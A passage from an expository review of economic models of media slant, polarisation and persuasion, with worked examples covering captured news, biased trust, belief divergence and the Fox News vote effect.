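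Slant doesn't always help the candidate it favours. If R's net news had been only 0.2, the median voter would have noticed how little her outlet had to report, assumed that L had the usual 1, and voted for L. When there is little news of either kind, too many people can switch sides. Suppose net news is 0.8 for L and 0.4 for R. Right-wing voters with positions up to 0.3 then switch to L, while left-wing voters between −0.1 and 0 switch to R. If positions are normally distributed with a median of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.3, L wins with 53% of the vote, although the median voter would prefer R if she knew everything. The published version of the paper adds that such switching can elect the wrong candidate even when the median voter is a centrist and centrists have unbiased news.

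Bernhardt and colleagues use the model to explain why Americans seemed more divided in 2004 than in 2000, although the shares calling themselves liberal, moderate or conservative had hardly changed. There was damaging news about both candidates in 2004, and in that case the model predicts voting on party lines. In Gallup polls, 71% of voters strongly supported their candidate that year, compared with 64% in 2000. In exit polls, the share who were undecided until the last week fell from 18% to 11%. These figures fit the model, but a president seeking re-election during a war could have produced them without slanted news. If Bernhardt and colleagues are right, the effect of polarisation on slant is also harder to measure, because slanted outlets can make an electorate look more polarised than its preferences are.

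### When a third outlet arrives

New competitors can add slant to a market that had none. If voters lie between −1.6 and 1.6, two balanced outlets earn 1.5 each, and neither slants because doing so would earn it 1.41. A third outlet would earn only 1 if it were balanced too, so it slants, say to the right, and earns 1.41. The two older outlets then share the remaining listeners and earn 0.98 each, so one of them does better by slanting to the left. Bernhardt and colleagues quote the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who argued that the rise of Fox News pushed CNN leftwards in the same way. The last balanced outlet keeps the moderates, so the voter at 0.3 is still well informed.

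They expect the opposite in a very polarised society. If both outlets already slant, a newcomer can stand out by being balanced, and mistakes become rarer. But a balanced outlet needs enough moderates to support it. Between −2 and 2, a newcomer would earn 0.75 by being balanced and 1 by copying one of the partisan outlets, so it would add to the slant.

### Rival interests that plant stories

Outlets also slant their news because outside groups influence it. In *Competitive Capture of Public Opinion*, Alonso and Padró i Miquel (2025) model two parties with opposite interests, such as energy companies and climate activists, who secretly spend money or effort to take control of individual news items. A party that captures an item can publish anything, true or false. An honest journalist writes any item that neither party captures. Readers have different priors, and they know how likely each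 party is to capture an item but not which items it has captured. Nobody in this model commits to a reporting rule, whereas Molavi and Gitmez assume such commitment.

The table shows a simple case with five kinds of report about candidate A. The last column gives the likelihood ratio readers use when A's backers capture one item in five and nobody captures any for B.

| Report | Honest frequency if A is good | Honest frequency if A is bad | Likelihood ratio if honest | Likelihood ratio with capture |
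|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very favourable | 20% | 5% | 4 | 1.63 |
| Favourable | 20% | 10% | 2 | 1.63 |
| Neutral | 45% | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| Unfavourable | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Very unfavourable | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If A's backers always published very favourable reports, readers would come to find these less convincing than favourable ones, and the backers would switch to favourable reports. They therefore mix the two so that readers find both equally convincing, in this case by publishing very favourable reports 76% of the time and favourable ones 24%. The probability that readers see either type of report is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52 if A is good and 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.32 if A is bad, a ratio of 1.63.

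Published news therefore becomes more extreme but affects beliefs less. When A is bad, very favourable reports rise from 5% of items to 19%, but readers give each one much less weight. Alonso and Padró i Miquel prove that this holds generally. Above some level of praise, readers treat all reports alike, so the honest reports from which they would have learned the most lose most of their influence. A researcher who measured slant by the wording of articles would overestimate how much such coverage changes readers' beliefs.

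Alonso and Padró i Miquel compare this pattern with Budak, Goel and Rao's study of American news articles. In that study, about 20% of *New York Times* articles leaned left and 10% right, while about 25% of Fox News articles leaned right and 14% left. Most articles at both outlets were neutral. They infer that the favoured side captures at most a quarter of the items at either outlet. Journalists with differing views could produce a similar mixture without any outside pressure.

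In this model, each side's efforts to capture news items tend to discourage the other's. Suppose a reader and A's backers both think A equally likely to be good or bad. If only A's backers capture items, and they capture a fifth of them, taking over one more honest item raises the reader's belief that A is good by 15 percentage points on average. If B's backers also capture a fifth, the gain is only 10 points. The reader now discounts bad news about A, so A's backers have less to fear from leaving an item alone. She also discounts good news more, because fewer items are honest.

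Economists call such efforts *strategic substitutes*, meaning that more effort by one side makes effort less worthwhile for the other. One party can then dominate a popular outlet even if the other could have captured it just as easily. This result depends on Alonso and Padró i Miquel's assumption that extra effort by one party mainly replaces honest reporting. If it mainly replaced the other party's stories, readers could end up trusting some reports more as capture increased, and one party's effort might no longer discourage the other's.

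### Readers who choose the outlet they can believe

When readers can choose between outlets, they tend to pick one whose captors share their views. For example, a sceptic who gives A a 35% chance of being good has prior odds of 0.54, so she would vote for A only after a report with a likelihood ratio of at least 1.86. If A's backers capture a fifth of an outlet's items, no report there has a ratio above 1.63, so reading it can't change her vote. If B's backers capture a fifth instead, praise of A is rare but keeps the ratios of 2 and 4 that it would have in honest reporting. Reading that outlet raises her chance of choosing correctly from 65% to 68%.

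As in the model of Bernhardt and colleagues, sceptics read one outlet and supporters the other, but here readers have no taste for agreeable news. They choose the outlet whose lies harm them least, and a supporter can safely ignore exaggerated praise that would not change her vote. Alonso and Padró i Miquel argue that this could explain experimental results on demand for slanted news that others have interpreted as evidence that readers want their beliefs confirmed.

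They have no general theorem about polarised audiences, but the example shows how the effect depends on what the parties want. Once a party has captured an item, the mixture of stories it publishes does not depend on readers' priors. The audience affects only how much capture is worth to the party. Suppose one outlet's readers all have a prior of 0.5 and then split into equal groups with priors of 0.1 and 0.9. If A's backers care about readers' average belief, the value of capturing one more item falls from 15 points to 6, because people who are nearly certain change their beliefs little. The parties therefore have less reason to interfere.

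If each party instead wants fervent supporters, and measures fervour by their odds, the same split makes capture about four and a half times as valuable. Alonso and Padró i Miquel call this wanting to "fire up the base". Such parties also respond to readers' choices. As more people choose outlets for their information, each party's supporters gather in one place. The party then captures more there and less elsewhere, which drives the outlets further apart and can make the media more slanted.

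### Reputation, specialisation and personal feeds

An outlet may slant towards its readers simply to seem accurate. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) start from the fact that readers who are unsure of an outlet's quality think better of it when it reports what they already believed. Suppose an outlet is equally likely to be good, and right in 90% of its reports, or useless, and right in half of them. A reader who is 80% sure that A is good raises her estimate that the outlet is good from 50% to 60% if it praises A, and lowers it to 34% if it criticises A. For a reader who is 90% sure, the figures are 62% and 26%. A reader who is 50% sure learns nothing about the outlet's quality from either report.

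Polarisation should therefore strengthen this motive if each camp has its own outlet. By slanting its reports, an outlet with equal numbers of readers at 20% and 80% would gain as much respect from one group as it lost from the other. In the model, slant also falls when readers can check reports against independent evidence, and Gentzkow and Shapiro find that competition between separately owned outlets can reduce it. By contrast, when outlets sell congenial news, a newcomer may add slant.

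Competition can also divide voters by changing which subjects outlets cover. In *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* by Perego and Yuksel (2022), competing firms provide less information on matters of common interest and more on those where people's preferences differ. Each reader learns about the aspects of a policy that matter most to her, so readers disagree more about the policy as a whole. In a large enough society, this leaves everyone worse off, even after accounting for the lower price of news. A measure of slant that only compared how outlets covered the same event would miss this effect.

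Polarisation can matter in another way when a platform gives each user a separate feed. *The Politics of Personalized News Aggregation* (Hu, Li and Segal, 2021) studies a platform that earns money from attention and reduces the news to a recommendation of one candidate or the other. Reading takes effort, so a voter reads only if the news might change her vote. If everyone must see the same news, the platform recommends each candidate equally often. With personal feeds, it mostly recommends a partisan's own candidate but occasionally gives strong evidence for the opponent, which makes the feed worth reading. For example, a right-wing voter might see mild support for the right-wing candidate 80% of the time and evidence four times as strong for the left-wing candidate the other 20%.

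Moving voters from the centre to the two ends therefore gives more people skewed feeds but leaves shared news even-handed. It can also bring the candidates' policies closer together if partisans are easier to attract than centrists. While centrists are a majority, candidates compete for them. Once centrists lose their majority, a candidate facing voters with separate feeds can gain by winning over any group. Hu and colleagues show that the easiest group to attract then limits how far apart the candidates' policies can be.

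Moderates may even prefer an outlet that leans against them. In *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* by Che and Mierendorff (2018), a left-wing outlet publishes news that favours the right only when the evidence is conclusive, and a right-wing outlet does the reverse. In one of the paper's examples, each outlet finds conclusive evidence against its own side, if it exists, 85% of the time. Suppose a voter is 70% sure that the right-wing candidate is better. If she can read only once, she has a 95.5% chance of choosing correctly with the right-wing outlet and 89.5% with the left-wing one. If she can read twice, she does better to start with the left-wing outlet. It will probably give her conclusive evidence for the right, and if it doesn't, she becomes doubtful enough to read on. Her chance of choosing correctly rises to 98.4%.

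In that example, voters with priors between 27% and 73% start with the opposing outlet. Those between 7% and 27%, or between 73% and 93%, read the outlet on their own side once and then decide. Voters more certain than that read nothing. A modest increase in polarisation would therefore lead more voters to read outlets on their own side, while an extreme increase would leave fewer people reading any outlet. Che and Mierendorff also find that moderates read the opposing side only when getting information takes little effort. When it takes more effort, everyone who still reads chooses an outlet on their own side.

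### Which assumptions decide the direction

The effect of polarisation on slant depends largely on whether the sender has to change anyone's mind. A sender who needs the votes of doubters loses credibility by slanting its messages, and a wider spread of opinion can increase that loss. If an outlet needs only an audience, slant can lose it listeners but does it no other harm. Polarisation reduces the number of people who want to hear both sides, so the outlet has less reason to avoid slant.

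Even an outlet of the second kind may stay balanced if it has no rival. In the electorate between −2 and 2, two competing outlets both slant, but a monopoly would earn 3 by reporting everything and 2.25 by slanting, because slanting would make listeners on the other side tune out sooner or not listen at all. A monopoly would begin to slant only if voters spread beyond about 3.7 on either side, so polarisation raises slant much sooner when each camp can have its own outlet.

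The effect of polarisation also depends on what readers know. If they know the rule and the sender keeps to it, they can reward a more truthful sender with their votes. If outsiders capture stories in secret, no single party can earn readers' trust by holding back, because readers can't see that it has. In that case, the effect depends on whether the parties want to shift average opinion or excite their own supporters.

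The effect of polarisation also depends on which voters move and how far. In the audience model, voters who move from 0.4 to 0.8 give a balanced outlet a reason to be the first to slant, but moderates who move from 0.1 to 0.4 do not, because they still prefer balanced news. For a persuader, the voters who matter are those near the point where a favourable message just wins them over.

A state broadcaster without competitors is closest to the single persuader, and American cable news is closer to the rival outlets. The partisan owner of a commercial channel wants both to win over doubters and to keep a loyal audience. As the public divides, keeping loyal viewers requires more slant, but winning over doubters may require less.

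## Can one slanted message push two camps further apart?

In the basic model, where voters know the sender's reporting rule, a message moves everyone's belief in the same direction. *Belief divergence*, in which the same message moves two people's beliefs in opposite directions, therefore requires something this model lacks. Many Americans believe they see it happening. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 67% attributed partisan disagreement over basic facts mainly to different interpretations of the same information.

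Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved in 2013 that one public message cannot shift one person's beliefs as a whole towards higher quality and another's towards lower quality, even if A can be mediocre as well as good or bad. The result holds for any finite number of quality levels. A message that shifts someone's beliefs downwards as a whole must be at least as likely when A is at its worst as when A is at its best. If it shifts someone else's upwards, the reverse must hold. Both can be true only if the message is equally likely at the two extremes, and repeating the argument for the levels in between shows that it carries no information.

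Averages, however, can move in opposite directions after the same message. Suppose A deserves a mark of 0, 5 or 10. A pessimist gives these marks probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and an optimist gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Both then learn that the mark is not 5. The pessimist's average falls from 3.5 to 2 and the optimist's rises from 6.5 to 8, so a survey that recorded only averages would show divergence. But the pessimist's probability of a 10 has also doubled, from 0.1 to 0.2.

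### Voters who disagree about the source

Suppose two voters both give A a 50% chance of being good. They know that a source has inside information about A, but they don't know whose interests it serves. A straight source praises A exactly when A is good, while a contrary one praises A exactly when A is bad, perhaps because it gains from bad government. One voter thinks there is a 90% chance that the source is contrary, and the other thinks there is a 10% chance.

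The source praises A. The first voter thinks praise had a 10% chance if A is good and a 90% chance if A is bad, so her belief that A is good falls to 0.1. The second voter's belief rises to 0.9. If the source had criticised A, the first voter's belief would have risen to 0.9 and the second's would have fallen to 0.1.

Both voters used Bayes' rule correctly. They would agree about what the praise meant if they knew which kind of source it came from. Because they don't know, each averages over the two kinds with her own weights, so the likelihood ratio of the praise is 1/9 for one and 9 for the other. They could not learn which kind it is just by following the source for years, because both expect either kind to praise half of all candidates. They would need to find out how the candidates it praised turned out.

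Ordinary distrust does not have this effect. Suppose a source is either straight or praises everybody. A voter who is 90% sure that it praises everybody still becomes slightly more favourable to A after hearing it praise A, moving from 0.5 to 0.53. She becomes less favourable only if she thinks the source is more likely to praise a bad A than a good one. Bauder, in *Study finds little agreement between Republicans and Democrats on media sources*, reports a Pew survey of 30 American news sources in which only Forbes and The Wall Street Journal were more trusted than distrusted by sympathisers of both parties. Disagreement about sources is therefore common, but a respondent who distrusts an outlet may either ignore its praise or take it as a warning.

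Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, in *Change My View*, argue that persuasion in such cases depends on people first coming to agree on the background assumptions they use to weigh evidence. They find support for this in 3,051 debates on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion.

### A sender who gains from disagreement

In *Polarizing persuasion*, Anderson and Pkhakadze (2025) study a sender who can exploit two receivers' disagreement about a fact that affects nobody's payoff. The receivers share a prior on the fact that matters to them, and the sender commits to a rule that may depend on both facts. Anderson and Pkhakadze prove that more disagreement about the payoff-irrelevant fact never leaves the sender worse off.

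To see how the sender can gain, suppose two voters both give A a 0.4 chance of being good. The government commissions audits of A from two firms, Red and Blue, and only one of the firms is competent. The first voter is 90% sure that it is Red, the second is 90% sure that it is Blue, and the government thinks either equally likely. The government arranges the audits so that they work as follows, and both voters know this:

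- If A is good, the competent firm always clears A, and the other firm condemns A 6.25% of the time.
- If A is bad, the competent firm condemns A 37.5% of the time, and the other firm always clears A.

When both firms clear A, both voters' beliefs rise to 0.5 and both vote for A. When the firms disagree, the voter whose favoured firm cleared A has their belief rise to 0.5 and votes for A, while the other voter's belief drops to about 0.01. A therefore never loses both votes. The government expects 87.5% of the vote, compared with the 80% it could get if the voters shared its view of the two firms.

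Molavi and Gitmez find that a wider spread of opinion makes a persuader's task harder in a single-peaked electorate, but the sender gains here because of what the voters disagree about. When voters' priors on A differ, as in the work of Alonso and Câmara, praise strong enough to convince a sceptic is stronger than a supporter needs. Here neither voter starts out harder to convince than the other, and their disagreement about the auditors leads them to interpret the same public report differently. This gives the sender some of the freedom of a platform that can send each voter a private message. The disagreement can't hurt the sender, because the sender can ignore the second fact and make its message depend only on A's quality.

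In the working version, *Polarizing Persuasion* (Anderson and Pkhakadze, 2023), the divergence can be very large, as measured by the gap the sender expects between the receivers' posteriors. For two broad classes of payoff, when the receivers disagree completely about the second fact, the sender's best rule produces an expected gap equal to the prior probability of the state the sender likes less. If the prior probability is 0.4 that A is good, and so 0.6 that A is bad, the expected gap would be 60 percentage points. The sender chooses this rule only because it maximises the sender's expected payoff, not out of any wish to divide the receivers.

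These results assume commitment, but a sender can sometimes use a second fact without commitment. In Pkhakadze's *Polarizing Cheap Talk*, the sender chooses what to announce after learning the facts. In one example, two people decide how much to give to a project. Each thinks the right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so without news each gives 50. The sender has reports from two consulting companies. The first person is certain that the first company is the reliable one, and the second person is certain that the second company is. The sender announces that the right amount is above 80 if the first company is reliable and below 80 if the second is. The first person then gives 90 and the second gives 40, for a total of 130 instead of 100.

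If the sender had announced the reverse, the two people would have swapped contributions and the total would still have been 130. A sender who cares about the total therefore has no reason to lie about which announcement is true. Everyone can predict the total in advance. Each person expects to give 50 on average, as Bayes' rule requires, and expects the other to be misled into giving more.

Both models have only two receivers, and the sender knows what each thinks about the second fact. A government addressing millions of voters would know only roughly what they think. It would also need a second fact that its messages could plausibly depend on.

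### When readers don't know the size of the slant

A reader may know which side an outlet favours but not by how much. Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, models each report as the sum of the true state, a fixed shift and random noise. Readers have normally distributed beliefs about both the state and the shift. After many reports the noise averages out and readers know the sum of the state and the shift exactly, but they cannot learn from further reports how much of it is shift.

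How they divide the sum depends on where they started. In the long run, a reader's estimate of the state is:

first estimate + K × (average report − the report she expected)

where K = (V + C)/(V + W + 2C). V is the variance of her initial belief about the state, W the variance of her belief about the shift, and C the covariance between the two. If she knew the shift exactly, W and C would be zero and K would be 1, so she would learn the truth. If she is equally unsure of the state and the shift, and sees no connection between them, K is 1/2.

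Take two readers for whom K is 1/2, and suppose an outlet gives A an average mark of 60 out of 100. The first reader thinks A deserves 40 and that the outlet adds about 40 points, so she expected an 80. Because the mark is lower than that, she reduces her estimate to 30. The second reader thinks A deserves 60 and that the outlet takes off about 20 points, so he expected a 40 and raises his estimate to 70. The gap between them permanently doubles, from 20 points to 40. Pkhakadze describes a similar case in which people read the same climate studies, but some believe that scientists exaggerate the human contribution to warming and others believe that they understate it.

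If both readers had expected no shift, they would have ended at 50 and 60. Uncertainty about the slant would have preserved half of their disagreement without widening it. This would be true even if the outlet were perfectly fair, as long as the readers doubted its fairness.

K can also be negative, and Suen calls a reader with a negative K a defiant learner. Such a reader believes that the shift and the state tend to move in opposite directions, for instance because an outlet flatters a candidate most when there is most to hide. If the state has a standard deviation of 10, the shift has a standard deviation of 20, and their correlation is −0.8, then K is −1/3. A report 30 points better than she expected then lowers her estimate of A by 10, because she takes good news as a sign of heavy flattery, and heavy flattery as a sign of a bad candidate. In Suen's model, two readers with the same initial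 estimates diverge only if one is defiant and the other is not. When all readers are equally defiant and expect the same shift, long exposure to one outlet increases their disagreement.

This requires a very suspicious reader, who is more uncertain about the shift than about the state and believes the two are closely linked. Disagreement about which way an outlet leans, as in the first example, is probably more common.

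When voters read the same message differently or react against it, this can also affect what parties offer. In Aytimur and Suen's *Information Quality, Disagreement and Political Polarisation* (2024), parties choose their platforms before voters receive the news. Voters who respond strongly to news, in whichever direction, are hard to predict, and parties that can't predict where the middle ground will be have less reason to move towards it.

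### How people decide which sources to trust

Readers in Suen's model already have opinions of an outlet. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, explain how such opinions could form. People in their model face a long series of issues, such as whether masks work or how common election fraud is, and never learn the right answers. They judge a source by how often it agrees with their own reasoning, which is weak and slightly biased towards their own side, though they believe it is unbiased.

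The weakness of their reasoning magnifies the bias. Let a be the correlation between a person's reasoning and the truth, and b its correlation with the conservative position. A source's reports have a correlation of α with the truth, which is the source's accuracy, and β with the conservative position. If the truth itself leans neither way, and all errors are otherwise unrelated, her reasoning and the reports have a correlation of aα + bβ. She thinks that b is zero, so she divides by a and concludes that the source's accuracy is:

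α + (b/a) × β

Suppose a conservative reader has a = 0.1, so she knows she can work out little by herself, and b = 0.04. She correctly estimates the accuracy of a neutral newspaper at 0.8. She estimates the accuracy of a conservative newspaper with α = 0.5 and β = 0.8 at 0.82, so she trusts it slightly more than the neutral one. A liberal with an equal and opposite bias estimates the same conservative newspaper's accuracy at 0.18. A bias that shows up as a correlation of only 0.04 is enough to produce these very different opinions of the same newspaper. Gentzkow and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 75% of conservative Republicans said they trusted Fox News and 77% of liberal Democrats said they distrusted it.

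If these two readers didn't know which side a report from the conservative newspaper favoured, they would still move in the same direction after reading it, though the conservative would move much further. The liberal would move the other way only if the newspaper were less accurate. With α = 0.3, its apparent accuracy for her is −0.02, so its reports would push her very slightly in the opposite direction. The model therefore explains how camps come to believe different things over many years better than it explains divergence after a single message.

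Disagreement also grows because the conservative notices that her conclusions lean conservative, believes that her reasoning is fair, and infers that the truth tends to lean that way too. She then approaches each new issue expecting the conservative position to be partly right. Reading a wider range of sources won't necessarily correct this, because she judges them all by the same faulty standard.

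The mechanism depends on people never finding out who was right, so it should be weaker for unemployment or petrol prices, which people experience directly, than for the extent of election fraud. The assumption that people overlook their own bias also matters, although Gentzkow and colleagues show that the results still hold if people suspect themselves of a small enough bias.

### Learning that issues go together

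In the two-voter example, the voters diverged about A but not about the source. Danenberg shows that people can diverge on every question at once, even if they trust a message equally and agree exactly on how it came about.

His example has two issues, economic policy and immigration, and on each, either the liberal or the conservative policy is better. The table shows the probabilities that two people assign to the four combinations.

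| Best combination of policies | Liberal-leaning person | Conservative-leaning person |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Liberal on economics, conservative on immigration | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Conservative on economics, liberal on immigration | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Conservative on both | 1/8 | 3/8 |

On each issue, the first person gives the liberal policy a 62.5% chance of being better and the second gives it 37.5%. They then learn from a message that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. Ruling out the mixed combinations leaves the first person with odds of three to one for the liberal pair, so her probability for the liberal policy rises to 75% on each issue, while the second person's falls to 25%.

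Both people had stayed moderate because they thought the mixed combinations were possible, and the message ruled those combinations out. Praise works the same way in the two-voter example, because it reveals that either A is good and the source is straight, or A is bad and the source is contrary. Those voters kept their views of the source only because they began at 50% on A. If one voter had started at 60% both on A being good and on the source being straight, and the other at 40% on both, praise would have moved the first to 69% on both and the second to 31%. This assumes that each voter treated the two questions as independent before hearing the message.

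Danenberg identifies which public information can have this effect permanently, however many messages people receive. The information must leave people unable to tell the true state from at least one other. With two issues, and under a mild technical condition, it must also meet three further requirements. The states it leaves possible and the states it excludes must each reach both extremes on every issue. It must not point clearly to high or low values overall, and it must not systematically pair a high value on one issue with a low value on the other. When each issue has only two positions, the only information that qualifies is that the issues are either both high or both low.

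Such divergence has limits. In the example, both people double the probability they give to the conservative pair, from 1/8 to 1/4 and from 3/8 to 3/4, and both also double the probability they give to the liberal pair. So they diverge on each issue separately, but their probabilities for the combinations change in the same direction. Danenberg proves that no single message can make people diverge in the strongest sense, which covers combinations of issues as well as each issue separately. A weaker kind of divergence, over whether the truth is high on several issues at once, can occur after one message but can't last.

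Danenberg's model has no sender, but a party that wanted firmer supporters could campaign on the claim that moderate mixtures of positions make no sense. This would make its opponents' supporters firmer too. The effect on the party's vote would depend on how voters combined the issues. If voters add up their positions, the divergence carries over to their overall views and can last, but it may not carry over at all if the issues matter to them mainly in combination.

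### Voters who believe what they would like to be true

All the voters so far have updated by Bayes' rule, even if some misjudged their own reasoning. In *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (Augias and Barreto, 2022), people bend their beliefs towards the outcome they would enjoy most, but incur a psychological penalty that grows with the distortion. A voter gets β if A wins and is good, and 1 − β if A loses and is bad. If she votes for A, she multiplies the Bayesian odds that A is good by e^(ρβ), where ρ measures how wishful she is. If she votes against A, she divides them by e^(ρ(1−β)). Voters with the same information but different stakes therefore end up with different beliefs.

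Suppose everyone's Bayesian belief is 0.4 without a message, ρ is 2, and three voters have β of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The sender only wants A to win. The middle voter switches at a Bayesian belief of 0.5, just as a voter without wishful thinking would, so the best slant is still 2/3 and voters get good news 80% of the time.

| Voter's β | Belief with no message | Belief after good news |
|---|---|---|
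| 0.25 | 13% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 73% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 82% |

Augias and Barreto add up the differences in belief between every pair of voters. They prove that, if preferences are symmetrical around the median, the message that wins the election makes this total as large as any message could. Winning requires just over half of the votes, so under the winning message nearly equal numbers of voters distort their beliefs in each direction.

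The table also shows that the sender causes little of this. Nobody moves away from A after good news, so beliefs do not diverge in the sense used here, and the gap between the outer voters grows only from 62 points to 64. Bad news proves that A is bad, so it leaves all three voters at zero. The expected gap with the message is therefore 51 points, compared with 62 without it.

More polarised preferences widen the gap in beliefs. When the outer voters have β of 0.1 and 0.9, their beliefs are 72 points apart after good news. The slant and A's chance of winning stay the same, as they did when voters were not wishful and the sender needed only the median voter.

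### When criticism helps the politician

A politician can also try to change what people think of the critics. *The Political Economy of Alternative Realities* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2024) models an intellectual elite, mainly the news media, that reports honestly on whether a politician is competent. The politician can spread propaganda describing an alternative reality in which the elite conspires to criticise the politician over ideology. Some voters are receptive to the propaganda and come to give this story a substantial probability. In truth, only bad politicians spread such propaganda, since good ones expect praise, but in the alternative reality every politician the elite dislikes has to spread it in self-defence.

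Suppose the propaganda raises a receptive voter's belief in the conspiracy to 50%. She initially thought the politician equally likely to be good or bad, and she knows that honest media would criticise a bad politician 80% of the time. The fact that the propaganda appeared fits the conspiracy better than reality, so her belief in the conspiracy rises further, to 67%, and she gives the politician a 33% chance of being good. The media then criticise the politician, which conspirators would certainly have done but honest reporters would have done only 80% of the time. Her belief in the conspiracy therefore rises to 71%, and her belief that the politician is good rises to 36%. If the media had praised the politician instead, she would have ruled out the conspiracy and given the politician no chance of being good.

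Such a politician therefore gains from criticism and loses from praise. In the two-camp electorate described earlier, critical outlets helped a sender because people believed the outlets' occasional praise. Here the criticism itself helps, and Szeidl and Szucs conclude that the politician will choose policies that provoke it, even harmful ones.

In this example, a voter who gives the conspiracy no credence doesn't move the other way, because the propaganda has already convinced her that the politician is bad. If good politicians sometimes spread propaganda too, criticism would lower her belief that the politician is good while raising the receptive voter's, and the two would diverge.

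Szeidl and Szucs note that Donald Trump's support among Republican voters rose after his four criminal indictments in 2023. Republicans' belief that the 2020 election was stolen rose at the same time, as the model predicts. Richard Nixon, by contrast, lost Republican support after Watergate. Szeidl and Szucs's explanation is that he led the more educated party of his day and couldn't plausibly claim that the intellectual elite was plotting against him. They also find that scandals brought Republican candidates for the House of Representatives more donations from Trump's supporters. Donations are harder to dismiss as insincere than poll answers, but people may give money to defend their side without changing their minds about the candidate.

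The weakest part of the model is its starting assumption that propaganda makes receptive voters take the conspiracy seriously. The model explains only what follows from that. It also assumes these voters don't consider that they hear about the conspiracy mostly when a bad politician needs it. If they did take this into account, their false belief would not keep growing.

### What data would separate the explanations

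Researchers who surveyed people about A before and after a message could detect divergence but not explain it. To explain it, they would also have to ask people, before the message, how likely the source would be to praise A if A were good and if A were bad. These two answers give each person's likelihood ratio, which Bayes' rule uses to predict which way that person will move. If people who gave the same two answers still moved in opposite directions, disagreement about the source could not be the reason.

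Varying the report would help show whether readers diverge because they disagree about an unknown shift. The two readers in Suen's model expected marks of 80 and 40, so they diverge only if the outlet's average mark is between 40 and 80. An average of 90 would raise both readers' estimates, and an average of 30 would lower both. Voters who take a source's praise as a warning would diverge most after its strongest praise. Defiant readers would respond in much the same way, but a survey could help tell the two groups apart by asking whether they think the outlet flatters bad candidates more than good ones.

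To test Danenberg's explanation, a survey would need to ask about combinations of policies. If people had learned that issues go together, they should all consider mixed packages less likely than before, including people whose views had moved apart on each issue.

Wishful thinking depends on stakes, so an experimenter can test for it by assigning them. If people have the same information and the same opinion of its source, but a coin toss decides who profits when A turns out to be good, Augias and Barreto's model predicts that their beliefs will differ, while Bayes' rule predicts that they won't. Wishful voters should also never think worse of A after favourable evidence, so if praise lowered people's opinion of A, that would point to one of the other mechanisms.

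An experiment could test Szeidl and Szucs's model by varying whether people first hear an accusation that the critics are conspiring, and whether the critics then praise or criticise the politician. Under the model, criticism should raise receptive people's belief in both the politician and the conspiracy, but only if they have heard the accusation.

Researchers could test the remaining explanation, trust based on biased reasoning, by telling people how an outlet's past reports had turned out. That trust should move towards the outlet's real accuracy, and the effect should be largest for people whose unaided guesses had been poor. Feedback should also reduce disagreement about contrary sources and unknown shifts, so it can't separate these explanations from each other. It would have little effect on wishful voters, who in Augias and Barreto's model already know exactly how reliable the message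 is.

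## What do field studies show about slanted media and votes?

Most field researchers observe votes but not the beliefs behind them. They compare people or places with more and less access to a slanted outlet and estimate how many votes the extra access changed. This gives some evidence on who switches and on whether voters discount slant. It gives much less evidence on how a sender chooses its slant, because the studies mostly compare levels of access to an outlet rather than differences in its content.

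### The persuasion rate

A one-point change in the vote is impressive if few people saw the message and most of them already agreed with it. To put such results on a common scale, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, use the *persuasion rate*, the share of people exposed to a message, and not already convinced, whose behaviour it changes:

persuasion rate = (y_T − y_C) / [(e_T − e_C) × (1 − y₀)]

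T is the group with more access to the message and C is the comparison group. In each group, y is the share who do what the sender wants and e is the share who receive the message. The share who would have done it with no message is y₀. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point, but 10% of the target group receive it and 80% would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

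Chiang and Knight studied newspaper endorsements in the 2000 presidential election. When *The Denver Post* unexpectedly endorsed the Democrat, Al Gore, his support among its readers was 55.1%, compared with 52.0% without the endorsement. That is a gain of 3.1 points out of the 48% of readers who would not otherwise have supported him, or a persuasion rate of 6.5%. *The New York Times* also endorsed Gore, as expected, and his support among its readers was 75.5% instead of 75.0%, a persuasion rate of 2%.

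A low persuasion rate can result from polarisation, from voters discounting a slanted message, or from few voters seeing it, so the rate alone does not identify the cause. For example, the three equal groups of voters with priors of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 do not support A without a message. With a slant of 1/2, good news persuades all of them, so the persuasion rate is 100%. If the outer groups move to 0.10 and 0.70, the rate falls to 50%, because only two groups still doubt A and one of them can no longer be persuaded. If the groups stay where they were and the slant rises to 0.75, the rate falls to 33%. With the original groups and slant, the rate appears to be 10% if only a tenth of voters saw the message but the researcher assumed that they all did.

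The formula can also give the wrong rate when the people who start watching an outlet differ from everyone else. Suppose half the electorate already supports A, but only 20% of the new viewers do. If the outlet convinces a tenth of the new viewers who don't already support A, A gains 8 points among new viewers. Dividing that by the 50% of the electorate who don't already support A gives a rate of 16% instead of 10%. If 80% of the new viewers had already supported A, the same calculation would give 4%. Jun and Lee (2023) show in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that the usual measure generally does not estimate the causal rate, and often overstates it.

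### The arrival of Fox News

The best-known field study uses the uneven spread of Fox News, a conservative cable channel that began broadcasting in October 1996. Cable companies had limited room for new channels and signed agreements with Fox at different times, so neighbouring towns often got it in different years. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared 9,256 towns in 28 states. About a fifth of the towns had Fox by the 2000 election. They estimated that its arrival raised the Republican share of the two-party presidential vote between 1996 and 2000 by 0.4 percentage points when they compared towns in the same congressional district (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.7), and by 0.7 points when they compared towns in the same county (0.4 to 1.0).

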